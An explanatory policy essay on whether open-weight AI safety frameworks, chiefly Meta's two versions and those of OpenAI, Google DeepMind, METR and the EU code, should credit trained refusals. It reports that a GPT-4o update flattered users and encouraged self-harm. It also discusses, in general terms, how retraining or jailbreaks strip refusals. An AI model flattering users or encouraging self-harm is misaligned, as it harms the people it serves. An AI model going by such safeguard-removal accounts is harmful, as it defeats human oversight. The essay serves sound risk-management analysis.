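# Should Safety Frameworks for Open-Weight AI Models Count Trained Refusals as Risk Mitigations?

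## Open weights, trained refusals and what it means to credit a safeguard

Companies offer large AI models to the public in two main ways. They can keep a model on their own computers and let people send it requests, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or they can publish it as an open-weight model, a file that anyone may download. Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon. Many also publish a safety framework, a set of rules for rating a model's severe risks and deciding on its release. When developers apply these rules to an open-weight model, they have to decide how much its refusals should count as a safeguard, given that anyone who downloads the model can alter it.

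### What a release of weights involves

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Its weights are numbers that set the strength of those connections. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, and after billions or trillions of examples they hold what the model has learned. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open models has about 117 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of computing on high-end chips to train. The finished file is about 61 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk, and a single data-centre chip can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, even though making it was very expensive.

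Someone who has the weights file can run the model privately, study its inner workings, train it further for a new purpose (fine-tuning) and pass on the changed version. Much of the value of open models comes from this freedom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions adapting models to under-resourced languages and to medical note-taking, and running them locally to keep sensitive data on site. Most of these releases are not "open source" in the usual sense, because developers hold back the training data and code. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to repurpose a model. Licences can forbid certain uses, but developers struggle to enforce them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited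 it.

A developer cannot take back the release of an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face can delete a model from its own pages, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for many casual malicious users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still post it elsewhere. A developer that starts with a closed model keeps the option of opening it later.

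The developer also cannot see how people use a model after release, because running it on a private machine leaves no record with the company that made it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list some substitutes, such as watching how people abuse comparable hosted models or inspecting the altered versions that appear on public sites. They concede that these do not fully make up for the missing information. A developer has to get its judgement right before release because it cannot recall a model and has little way to learn of its misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this reason for concentrating on the pre-release stage.

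### Declining to answer and not knowing the answer

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first of two main training phases, by processing an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add refusals in the second phase, post-training. *Frontier Mitigations*, from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes several methods. Developers train the model to imitate example conversations in which it declines dangerous requests. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm then rewards the model for producing the kind that people preferred. In a newer variant, another AI system judges the answers against written principles. Developers generally combine these methods.

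A trained refusal is a habit of response. The Forum acknowledges that current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour without altering its underlying capabilities. This fits with what Casper and colleagues observe, that models gain most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that developers find it hard to remove that knowledge afterwards.

Suppose a user asks two models how to make a certain toxin and gets nothing useful from either. One model has learned the relevant chemistry but has also learned to refuse such questions, while the other never encountered that chemistry in its training data. For this user, the two models are equally safe. But someone willing to alter them would have to supply the chemistry to the second model, where the ability is absent, whereas the first already contains it and the ability is only suppressed.

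Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous capabilities by filtering hazardous material out of the pre-training data. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, filtering especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and then also trained the model to refuse. Tse and colleagues regard filtering as one of the most durable current defences, since nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. However, a user can put the missing information into the prompt or let the model search for it. The Forum adds that models may piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources, and that much of the biology relevant to weapons is also relevant to vaccines, so a thorough filter would make the model worse at legitimate work.

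Suppressed ability is easier to bring back, because a short course of further training removes a model's refusals and leaves most of its ability intact. Researchers use "tamper resistance" to mean how much effort it takes someone who has a model's weights to undo a safeguard. Casper and colleagues think tamper-resistance techniques can at most make harmful retraining laborious, since enough retraining will defeat any safeguard.

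Not everyone who wants a model without refusals has to remove them personally. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model by their means, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to groups with the resources of a developer. They stress that these levels affect each other. A skilled team can remove the refusals and post the altered model, which an ordinary user can then download and run. Still, Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and their worry is about the highly motivated few. Whether refusals prevent misuse therefore depends partly on how persistent the user is. Casual misusers take a model as they find it and give up when it refuses, while a determined actor is willing to alter the model or look for an altered copy.

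### The safeguards that stay behind

On a hosted model, refusals are one of several layers of protection. Separate programs called classifiers read requests and answers and can block either. Staff may review conversations that the classifiers flag. The company keeps logs that it can search for patterns of abuse, closes the accounts of people it catches, and may verify a customer's identity before unlocking sensitive functions. If a user finds a wording that gets past the refusals (a jailbreak), a classifier may still block the answer, and the company can fix the weakness for all users at once.

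All of that runs on the company's computers, outside the weights. A developer can publish a classifier alongside an open model, but the person who runs the model decides whether to use it, and leaving it out takes no skill. Tse and colleagues still see some use in these add-ons for preventing accidents, deterring unsophisticated abusers and giving honest businesses something to build on. OpenAI warned such businesses that in some settings they would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. It also acknowledged that after release it could neither add mitigations to gpt-oss nor revoke anyone's access.

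Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply once the weights are released. Taken literally, that is too strong, because filtering the training data also has a lasting effect on the model, as they say elsewhere in the document. The claim does hold for a model that has already acquired a dangerous ability, where the remaining risk depends largely on whether the trained refusals last.

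### From a risk rating to a release decision

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in vocabulary and strictness, but they typically follow the same steps.

The developer begins with threat scenarios, which describe how a given kind of actor could use a model to cause a catastrophic outcome. In one scenario from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, small cells of people with low or moderate skill acquire the ability to carry out complex chemical or biological work. The choice of actor matters because a model that greatly increases what an amateur can do may offer a professional nothing new. Testers then look for uplift, meaning how much the model improves that actor's ability to do harm compared with the tools already available. The developer uses the results to assign a pre-mitigation risk, the rating the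 model gets before any safeguard is counted. Tests of an open-weight candidate may include worst-case testing, in which testers remove the model's refusals and train it further for dangerous tasks.

If the rating is above the developer's limit, the developer builds safeguards, tests how well they hold up, and rates the model again. This second rating is the residual risk. Senior staff compare it with the limit and decide whether to release the model, ask for more safeguards or choose a more restricted form of access. Some developers also consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from models and tools already available. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together add a large amount.

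The credit that a developer gives its safeguards is the difference between its risk ratings before and after they are applied. Suppose a model could substantially help a small group produce a known chemical weapon. The developer rates it "high" before safeguards, and its framework forbids the release of a "high" model. The developer then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. In new tests the model refuses nearly all of them, including those in disguised wording, and the developer rates the residual risk "moderate", which the framework allows. The developer has credited the refusals with lowering the risk by one level, and it could not release the model without that credit. If the model had been rated "moderate" before safeguards, the developer could have released it without deciding how much credit refusals deserve, so the question only becomes pressing for models that are too dangerous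 to release without it.

If the company hosts this model, the drop from "high" to "moderate" depends on refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account bans together, and each can cover for some failures of the others. If the company publishes the weights, only the refusals are left to justify the drop. The test results might be identical in both cases, but once the weights are public, a dangerous user may end up running a different model from the one the testers examined.

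A developer can also credit refusals without saying so. If it runs its first tests on a model that already refuses, it will see low scores on dangerous tasks and may assign a "moderate" rating from the outset. The report then shows no drop between the ratings, and so no credit, even though the refusals had the same effect. Readers of a risk report therefore need to know which version of the model the testers used.

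There is also no agreed way to check how much credit a safeguard deserves. Ratings such as "high" and "moderate" are judgements about scenarios that have not happened, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, whether a developer is right to judge a risk acceptable. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and they ask developers to report that uncertainty.

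There are three broad positions on how much credit an open-weight model's refusals should get. Under full credit, a developer lowers the model's risk rating as much as it would for a hosted model with the same refusals and test results. Under partial credit, it counts the refusals in threat scenarios involving casual misuse but not in those involving determined actors. Under no credit, it rates the model as though the refusals did not exist.

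## What Meta's two frameworks say about refusals

Meta publishes open-weight models, and its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 ruled out releasing any model with a "high" risk rating. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, allows release if safeguards first reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Meta does not state in either document how much an open model's refusals should count. That depends on smaller provisions about which version of a model the testers examine and what kind of attacker they assume.

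### The 2025 rule: "Do not release"

Meta (2025) wrote version 1.1 of the *Frontier AI Framework* in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed in May 2024. The framework covers six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons, and describes threat scenarios for each. Meta sorts its models into three levels by how much they would help someone carry out any of these scenarios.

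A "moderate" model would not provide significant uplift, and Meta may release it. A "high" model would provide significant uplift, but not enough to make a scenario achievable. Meta's instruction for this level is "Do not release", and only a core research team has access. A "critical" model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta then stops development and limits access to a small number of experts.

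"Uniquely enable" is a demanding test. Meta takes it to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model, so a model arguably doesn't meet the test if a rival's would work just as well. Meta's uplift studies make a similar comparison at lower risk levels, measuring what people can do with the model against what others can do with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. The rating therefore depends on marginal risk from the start. A model may be rated "moderate" because it is weak or because something equally dangerous is already available. In either case, Meta can release it without asking whether its refusals will last.

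Meta bans the release of "high" models, apparently without exception, but in the same row of its table it also commits to reducing the risk to moderate levels, and it does not explain what happens once it has succeeded. On a strict reading, the model still cannot be released, so even very good refusals make no difference to the decision. On a lenient reading, the model drops to "moderate" and becomes eligible for release, so refusals may matter a great deal. Elsewhere Meta states that it will not release a model externally if evaluations indicate a "high" risk, which supports the strict reading. The decision procedure supports the lenient one, since leaders consider the residual risk and can ask for more mitigations before they approve a release. The strict reading seems more natural given the label, but the wording does not exclude the lenient one.

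Meta's list of example mitigations in version 1.1 has four entries:

- fine-tuning
- misuse filtering and response protocols
- sanctions screening and geogating, which means blocking users by location
- staged release, to give the outside world time to prepare

The list is the same for hosted and open models, although most of the entries depend on the company controlling access. Screening can restrict who downloads the weights, but it can't stop those people from passing on copies. "Fine-tuning" is the only entry that changes the weights, and it presumably includes refusal training. Meta doesn't indicate that this safeguard is less effective once outsiders can fine-tune the model themselves.

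Meta says a full release may consist of "pre-trained and/or fine-tuned versions", and version 2 keeps almost the same definition. If Meta publishes the pre-trained version, there are no trained refusals to count as a mitigation.

In version 1.1, Meta also promises to test how well mitigations hold up, using methods such as adversarial prompting, jailbreak attempts and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. It makes this promise only for models that it is not considering for external release, a group that by its definition includes the models that run inside its own products. It makes no equivalent promise for models whose weights it plans to publish, which give attackers the most freedom.

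The arrangement would make sense if every model Meta released were safe even without refusals. Only in-house models would then need safeguards that hold, and the framework would amount to a no-credit rule. But Meta would have to establish the "moderate" rating on a model that does not refuse, and version 1.1 does not require this. Meta commits to accounting for the tools and scaffolding (software built around a model to help it complete tasks) that an attacker might add, but does not mention an attacker who retrains the model. A developer following this text could therefore implicitly credit refusals by testing a model that still has them.

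### The 2026 rule: "Deploy with mitigations"

Version 2 keeps the three levels but changes both the conditions for entering them and what follows.

| Level | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (in version 2, "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Release. | Could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Deploy. |
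| High | Significant uplift, but does not enable a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations. |

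In the change log at the end of version 2, Meta writes that all three levels now permit it to proceed, provided it has validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the new version, adds that the same standards apply whether a model is open, available through controlled access or closed. The permission therefore covers open-weight models.

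To "substantially contribute" to an outcome, a model only has to be a material factor in it. This is a much lower bar than uniquely enabling the outcome, but it is less clearly lower than "significant uplift", the actual test for a "high" rating in version 1.1. More models may get that rating under version 2, but its consequences are also milder. In 2025 the main question was which level a model belonged to. Since April 2026, Meta can reconsider a "high" model after safeguards, so the credit it gives those safeguards can decide whether it publishes the weights.

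Meta now keeps the two ratings separate. It defines its risk levels as assessments of a model before mitigation and says that the tests behind them typically use a version without safety mitigations. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, two posts named in version 2, then assign the level. The word "typically" allows exceptions, but the rule mostly prevents mitigations from lowering a risk level unnoticed.

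Meta was still reporting separate ratings in the autumn. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that the company could not rule out "high" chemical and biological risk for its Muse Wonder models without safeguards, and judged the risk moderate or lower with them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published in October, refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so the April 2026 wording may no longer be in force.

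### Testing a model that others can retrain

Version 2 comes closest to treating open weights as a special case in its rules for preparing a model for testing. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, or letting customers fine-tune the model through its servers, it commits to "domain-specific capability training" to estimate the most that an outsider could get out of the model. Tests may also include a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, but Meta doesn't commit to this. Without such a version, the results of the domain training would be hard to interpret, since testers can learn little about the ability of a specialised model that still declines to answer.

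For cybersecurity, Meta specifies how testing depends on the planned release. Testers examine the base model if it is only for internal use. They add scaffolding and tools if the model will be available in Meta's own apps or through its servers, and they also fine-tune it if its weights will be open. The same model can therefore receive different ratings depending on how it is released.

Suppose a model solves 70% of the simple hacking exercises in its best category when it gets ten attempts at each. Meta's cut-off is 75%, so Meta would rate the model "moderate or lower" for hosted use. If fine-tuning raises the score to 80%, Meta would provisionally rate the model "high" as a candidate for open-weight release, and would not release the weights until it had run harder tests. The ratings differ because of what outsiders could do with the weights, and neither rating accounts for refusals at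 this stage.

In Version 2, Meta promises to test the robustness of its mitigations even for models it plans to open, which the 2025 text oddly excluded. Meta takes narrower availability and security against theft into account only when it is not considering an open release. It assumes "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose abilities fit the way it deploys the model. These adversaries send requests and try jailbreaks against a hosted model, and for an open one Meta "would additionally consider adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training".

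This clause is the strongest support in either framework for giving refusals little credit. A mitigation should withstand the attacks that are realistic for the planned release. For open weights, Meta counts retraining as one of those attacks, and retraining removes ordinary refusals.

However, "consider" is a weak verb for such an important provision. Testers could comply by retraining the model and repeating every refusal test, or by discussing retraining and concluding that the actors in a given scenario would be unlikely to try it. Meta says its assessments may account for monetary costs and other barriers to misuse, such as access to computing power, restricted materials or laboratories. A developer inclined to approve a release could argue that a small cell with little technical skill would not retrain a model as large as Meta's.

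That argument would leave out altered copies. In version 2, an attacker is someone who can change the model's behaviour, and Meta has no separate provision for someone who downloads a copy that a stranger has already changed. If Meta judges what is realistic only by the skills of the actor in the scenario, it will underestimate what that actor can obtain.

### An 80% pass mark and a 40% pass mark

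Meta names refusals as a mitigation for chemical and biological risks. These refusals may come from the model's safety training or from separate systems that block dangerous output after deployment. In each release decision, Meta assesses what level of refusal may be enough to reduce the risk in each threat scenario. If a model's risk was "high" before mitigation, Meta will not deploy it externally without "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards withstand attacks well enough to bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

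Meta gives one numerical example of what it would accept. The example uses BioTIER, a refusal test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that includes information relevant to developing biological weapons. The model must refuse or respond safely in at least 80% of cases, and in at least 40% "against all adversarial attacks within a typical adversarial attack portfolio". Meta calls the example illustrative and says it may raise the requirement where a model's capabilities or deployment increase the risk.

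These pass marks are not very strict, even for a hosted model. If the test had 100 questions, a model could answer 20 unsafely when asked directly and 60 unsafely under attack, and still pass.

The meaning of "all" is also unclear. The 40% could apply to each attack separately, or to the questions the model still refuses under every attack. Suppose one jailbreak unlocks questions 1 to 60 and another unlocks questions 41 to 100. The model would pass on the first reading, because it refuses 40% of the questions under each attack, but clearly fail on the second, because it refuses none under both. An attacker who tried both jailbreaks would get an answer to every question, and nothing limits the number of attempts on a privately run model.

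For open weights, though, what is in the "portfolio" matters much more than the percentages. Suppose Meta plans to publish a model it has rated "high" because a refusal-free version could help a small cell through complex biological work. The finished model has good refusals, responding safely to 95 of 100 BioTIER questions, and to 55 under the most effective jailbreak.

If the portfolio includes retraining, testers must also train the model to comply and run the questions again. The retrained model might respond safely to three, far below 40, so the model fails and its residual risk stays "high". Meta cannot release it, and the refusals count for almost nothing despite their good results in the other tests. A model that lacked the relevant knowledge could still respond safely after this retraining, but Meta rated this one "high" because it could help.

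If the portfolio contains only jailbreaks, the model passes with 95 and 55. If the rest of the evidence is equally good, Meta can lower the rating to "moderate" and publish the weights. Meta would then be giving the refusals full credit for making the danger acceptable, after removing them to find out how dangerous the model was.

The first reading fits the whole document better. The clause about retraining appears in the general rules for judging mitigations, which come before the sections on individual risks and apply to all of them. The clause would have little purpose if the main test of refusals for an open model left retraining out. Meta also writes of ensuring consistent refusal against state-of-the-art attacks that have already been discovered, and retraining has been known for years. No open model with ordinary refusals could meet that standard if it is taken literally.

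There are still reasons to think that Meta had jailbreaks in mind. The criterion applies to external deployment in general, and most external deployments do not involve publishing weights. The word "typical" suggests a standard set of prompts, and Meta discusses state-of-the-art attacks separately, partly as a topic for further research. A pass mark of 40% is also a strange choice for a test that open models would nearly always fail. If Meta had intended that result, it could have kept "Do not release" for open weights.

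Raising the pass mark would not solve the problem. Even if Meta required open models to score 90% under attack, a refusal test that used only jailbreaks would not cover the version of the model that a determined actor would use.

Version 2 allows partial credit for refusals because Meta considers them separately for each threat scenario. Meta could count them where the likely misuser is casual and ignore them elsewhere. However, a model is rated "high" if it could substantially contribute to *any* scenario. If its refusals fully dealt with one scenario but not with another in which a well-resourced group produces a high-impact biological agent, the rating would remain "high".

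Partial credit could therefore permit a release only if every scenario the model would otherwise advance involved people who give up when it refuses. Meta describes few such people. The least capable actors in its biological scenarios are small cells with low or moderate skill, and someone trying to make a weapon may be unskilled but very persistent.

Meta sets no numerical refusal criterion for cybersecurity. It promises tests to ensure that a deployment consistently refuses requests for high-risk capabilities or responds in a low-risk way. It also wants to give qualified customers access to some of those capabilities, which requires knowing who the customers are. When a model reaches the relevant capability threshold, Meta will test it again with the system-level mitigations available in the planned deployment, such as classifiers, rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging.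 The limit to available mitigations may matter most, because nearly all of these are unavailable in an open release. Meta also promises to study whether a capability helps defenders more than attackers, but it does not say whether a greater benefit to defenders could make up for weak refusals.

Version 2 commits Meta to counting refusals as a mitigation, leaving them out of the first rating, and taking retraining seriously when it releases a model openly. But Meta can still leave retraining out of the portfolio, and all the credit given to refusals can depend on that choice.

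Outsiders should at least be able to see which attacks Meta chose, because it promises to list and justify them in a preparedness report, its published account of a model's tests and safeguards. Meta also promises to update the report when a closed model becomes open. But it only commits to publishing reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so a report could come out after the weights. If a critic then spotted a missing attack, Meta could no longer change the copies already downloaded.

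### Old criticisms and the new text

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, published *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) three days after version 1.1 of the framework appeared. The group welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticised the thresholds as narrow and ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario if another model could do the same, or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon themselves.

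Version 2 addresses much of this. A model no longer has to be unique to receive a "high" rating, and Meta has also changed which outcomes the framework can include. The 2025 version included only outcomes that nobody could bring about with existing tools and resources. The 2026 version specifies tools and resources "without access to general-purpose AI", so Meta can no longer exclude an outcome because a competitor's chatbot already makes it possible. The definition of uplift studies keeps the older comparison, since the control group may still use existing AI models. This matters for open weights because, if a comparable open model is already circulating without its refusals, an uplift study can show little difference, and Meta might arrive at "moderate" without crediting refusals.

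The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to possess *all* the enabling capabilities for a threat before it crossed a threshold, so a model that helped with one important step might stay below it. The first round of tests in version 1.1 did look for all of them. Meta has dropped that wording, and one of its cyber tests now checks whether a model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back. The group's complaint that Meta covered only misuse also no longer applies, since version 2 adds the risk that humans lose control of an AI system.

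The vagueness about mitigations has proved harder to fix. The 2025 version had four short entries, one of them just "fine-tuning", and readers could not tell from them whether a safeguard was good enough. Version 2 is far more specific. It names a test, sets pass marks and describes the attackers, but most of this detail helps readers judge a hosted model. Version 2 has more text than the 2025 version that bears on whether refusals can justify publishing a "high" model's weights, but it still has no definite rule.

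Finally, the Center for AI Policy pointed out that US law did not then require Meta to follow its own framework, and called for binding, independent safety evaluations. Version 2 names the officials responsible, adds a procedure for employees to report breaches and gives Meta's board a supervisory role, but these checks are all internal. Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate", and the two officials who assign a model's first rating can also decide that its safeguards are good enough for release.

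## What other developers, expert reports and regulators require

Like Meta, most other developers leave open whether trained refusals can count as risk mitigations when they decide whether to release a model's weights. OpenAI and Google both take into account what outsiders can do with published weights, but neither has a definite rule on whether refusals can still count. The clearest rules come from voluntary guidance. California now requires large companies to follow their own frameworks but lets them decide how much credit to give refusals.

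### Safeguards that depend on keeping the weights

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It notes that deployment safeguards, including refusal training, work only while the developer has secure possession of the weights. On its face, this means refusals shouldn't count as a mitigation in an open release. But METR makes the point in passing and doesn't discuss casual misusers, who would still encounter the refusals.

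Magic, a company developing AI for programming, similarly warns that measures such as refusal training are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession", and concludes that it must guard the weights against theft. Publishing the weights would have the same effect as theft, but Magic doesn't say so in the passages that METR quotes.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's requirements for its more dangerous models, which METR quotes, rules out open weights in practice. Anthropic must show that it will find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in catastrophic risk. It could not show this for copies on other people's computers, however well the model refused harmful requests at first.

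NVIDIA recognises that retraining can reduce how often a model refuses dangerous requests. It responds by restricting fine-tuning without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its own tool for adapting models. That may work for customers who use the tool, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use other software. NVIDIA also promises to restrict access to a frontier model's weights "initially", but METR quotes no rule on whether refusals would still count as a mitigation if the company later published the weights.

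Amazon is more optimistic and says it trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers. If tests showed that this resistance held up against people with full control of the weights, there would be a case for giving it some credit as a mitigation. But Amazon's claim is about customers, whose fine-tuning a company can monitor and limit. It also conflicts with the view of Casper and colleagues that enough retraining defeats any safeguard.

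### Testing without refusals, releasing with them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most specific testing commitment of the large American developers' frameworks. In the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI says it will test a model variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It also says testers should match their methods to the access outsiders will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Deciding to publish the weights of an existing hosted model can also require a new assessment. These provisions make it hard for refusals to lower the first rating unnoticed.

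OpenAI is less specific about the second rating. A model that reaches its "High" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. OpenAI selects these by identifying the plausible ways severe harm could occur in the proposed deployment, finding safeguards against each, and deciding how to measure them and what result is good enough. OpenAI doesn't say so, but if the model is to be released for download, retraining is plainly one of those ways, and ordinary refusals would fail the test.

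The gap matters more because of the baseline OpenAI uses for its "High" level. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether the model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Comparison with a rival's open model from 2026 therefore can't make OpenAI's model look harmless, as it might in one of Meta's uplift studies. Once a model is "High", OpenAI has to rely on its safeguards to justify a release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, so the wording may soon change.

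Google DeepMind describes the problem more directly and then leaves itself more room. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company warns that a release of weights may enable the removal of "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". It still allows such releases. When a model reaches a critical level of capability for misuse, Google DeepMind sets two conditions for external deployment:

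- Deployment safeguards, which include safety training, have brought the residual risk to an acceptable level.
- The weights have adequate protection against theft, or the company judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

The second condition lets Google DeepMind give up control of the weights if it thinks the benefits are large enough. The first condition still applies, but it is unclear how an open model could meet it. Google DeepMind says it may consider how likely it is that someone will circumvent or deactivate a safeguard, which should count heavily against refusals. But its example of good evidence is a test where the model's refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks together suggest that attackers are unlikely to succeed. An open model could do well on that test even if someone could remove its refusals a day after release.

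A developer can also meet the first condition without relying on refusals. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If another public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google DeepMind considers the marginal risk of releasing its own model likely to be low.

Some companies come closer to giving refusals full credit. xAI accepts the risk of deploying a system that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. This is stricter than the 80% pass mark in Meta's example, though the questions differ. But xAI measures the behaviour of the finished system, and the passages METR quotes make no exception for open weights. If xAI applied this criterion to an open model, a high refusal rate alone could justify the release.

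A framework can also credit refusals through its definition of a low risk rating. Microsoft gives its lowest rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to a model that either "does not respond to queries" about such attacks or responds with public information. By itself, this definition would give the lowest rating to a very dangerous model that refused. Microsoft guards against this by committing to test a model's full abilities, including by fine-tuning it. METR found a similar commitment in only seven of the twelve frameworks. Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had none, so their testers could more easily mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

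### Guidance written for open models

Tse and colleagues propose a definite rule, which the company frameworks lack. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and recommend full open-weight release only for models in the green zone. To qualify, a model's residual risk must be broadly acceptable both as released and in modified forms, including "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants". Refusals can't help a model qualify, because its risk must also be acceptable with them removed.

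Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and they call worst-case testing "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. The two precautions partly overlap, because a developer that has tested a fine-tuned version of its model has already accounted for much of what outsiders could do. Tse and colleagues justify the lower threshold on the grounds that an open model reaches a wider range of people and settings.

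It is less clear whether refusals count in their yellow zone, which contains models whose risks are tolerable only with mitigations. Developers may offer such models to vetted researchers, host them, or release them in stages, and a staged release can end with the publication of the weights. Tse and colleagues don't say whether the model must first move into the green zone. If it need not, developers might still get some credit for refusals at the last stage.

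Z.AI's release of its model GLM-5.3 leaves the same uncertainty. The company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example of choosing a release channel. They don't report whether the evaluations covered a version of the model without refusals, or what result would have stopped the release. Their document, which Z.AI helped write, makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.AI to applying the zones to its next model.

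METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows what a hypothetical developer might write to follow the European Union's code of practice, sets a stricter rule for chemical and biological weapons. One of its risk levels covers models that significantly improve a non-expert's chances of making or using such a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. A hosted model at this level would need identity checks, monitoring, filters and robust refusals, and thousands of hours of attacks must fail to produce a universal jailbreak. The developer would not release such a model with open weights, whatever its score on refusal tests.

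The same draft is much less strict about cyberattacks. For a model that could carry out damaging attacks autonomously, the hypothetical developer promises "best-effort" refusal training and filtering, along with identity checks and monitoring. The developer doesn't rule out publishing such a model's weights, although it could not check users' identities or monitor use afterward. METR cautions that the draft is not necessarily its idea of a good framework, and that the European code does not prescribe these risk levels.

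The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include developers of both open and hosted models, gives no rule on whether trained refusals count. It says only that open-weight releases may call for different approaches. But it describes a method that could give refusals partial credit. Analysts start with the risk of the model without safeguards. They then combine test data on how much effort it takes to get around each safeguard with expert estimates of how many adversaries there are, what resources they have and how much time they would spend. Finally, they vary these assumptions to see which ones affect the result most.

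An open model's refusals take little effort to get around, so an estimate of its residual risk would depend mostly on experts' beliefs about how persistent would-be attackers are, and those beliefs are hard to test. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers and researchers have begun to explore this kind of modelling. It also reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect adversaries to have. For an open model, that would mean giving testers the weights and letting them retrain it.

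Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel would let developers release a model openly only if they have credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. Under that standard, a safeguard could count as a mitigation if it proved durable. Özcan and colleagues also point out that, without common standards, one company can openly release a model that another would consider too dangerous. A strict rule at one company would therefore do little to reduce total risk if its competitors gave their refusals full credit.

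### The European code and fine-tuning attacks

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice finalized in July 2025 describes how they can comply. Open models that pose systemic risks are not exempt, so their providers have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents, as Tse and colleagues note. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to comply with the Act in some other way.

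Measure 5.1 of the code requires signatories to use safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)" and to take into account how they release and distribute the model. This is the closest thing to an official rule on removable safeguards. The code also lets signatories proceed only if they find the model's systemic risks acceptable, and it lists fine-tuning as one way to elicit a model's full capabilities in tests.

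Suppose a signatory has a model whose chemical risks would be unacceptable without refusals. If it hosts the model and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, the refusals mainly have to withstand jailbreaks. If it publishes the weights, they also have to withstand fine-tuning attacks, and ordinary refusals don't. On this reading, the code doesn't count ordinary refusals as a mitigation for open-weight models in the cases where a developer would need them to count.

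A signatory could read the sentence more loosely, though that seems strained for an open release, given the instruction to consider how the model is distributed. Fine-tuning is only an example, joined to jailbreaking by "or", and "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement. The company could argue, as Meta's wording also permits, that the small group in its threat scenario would never retrain a large model.

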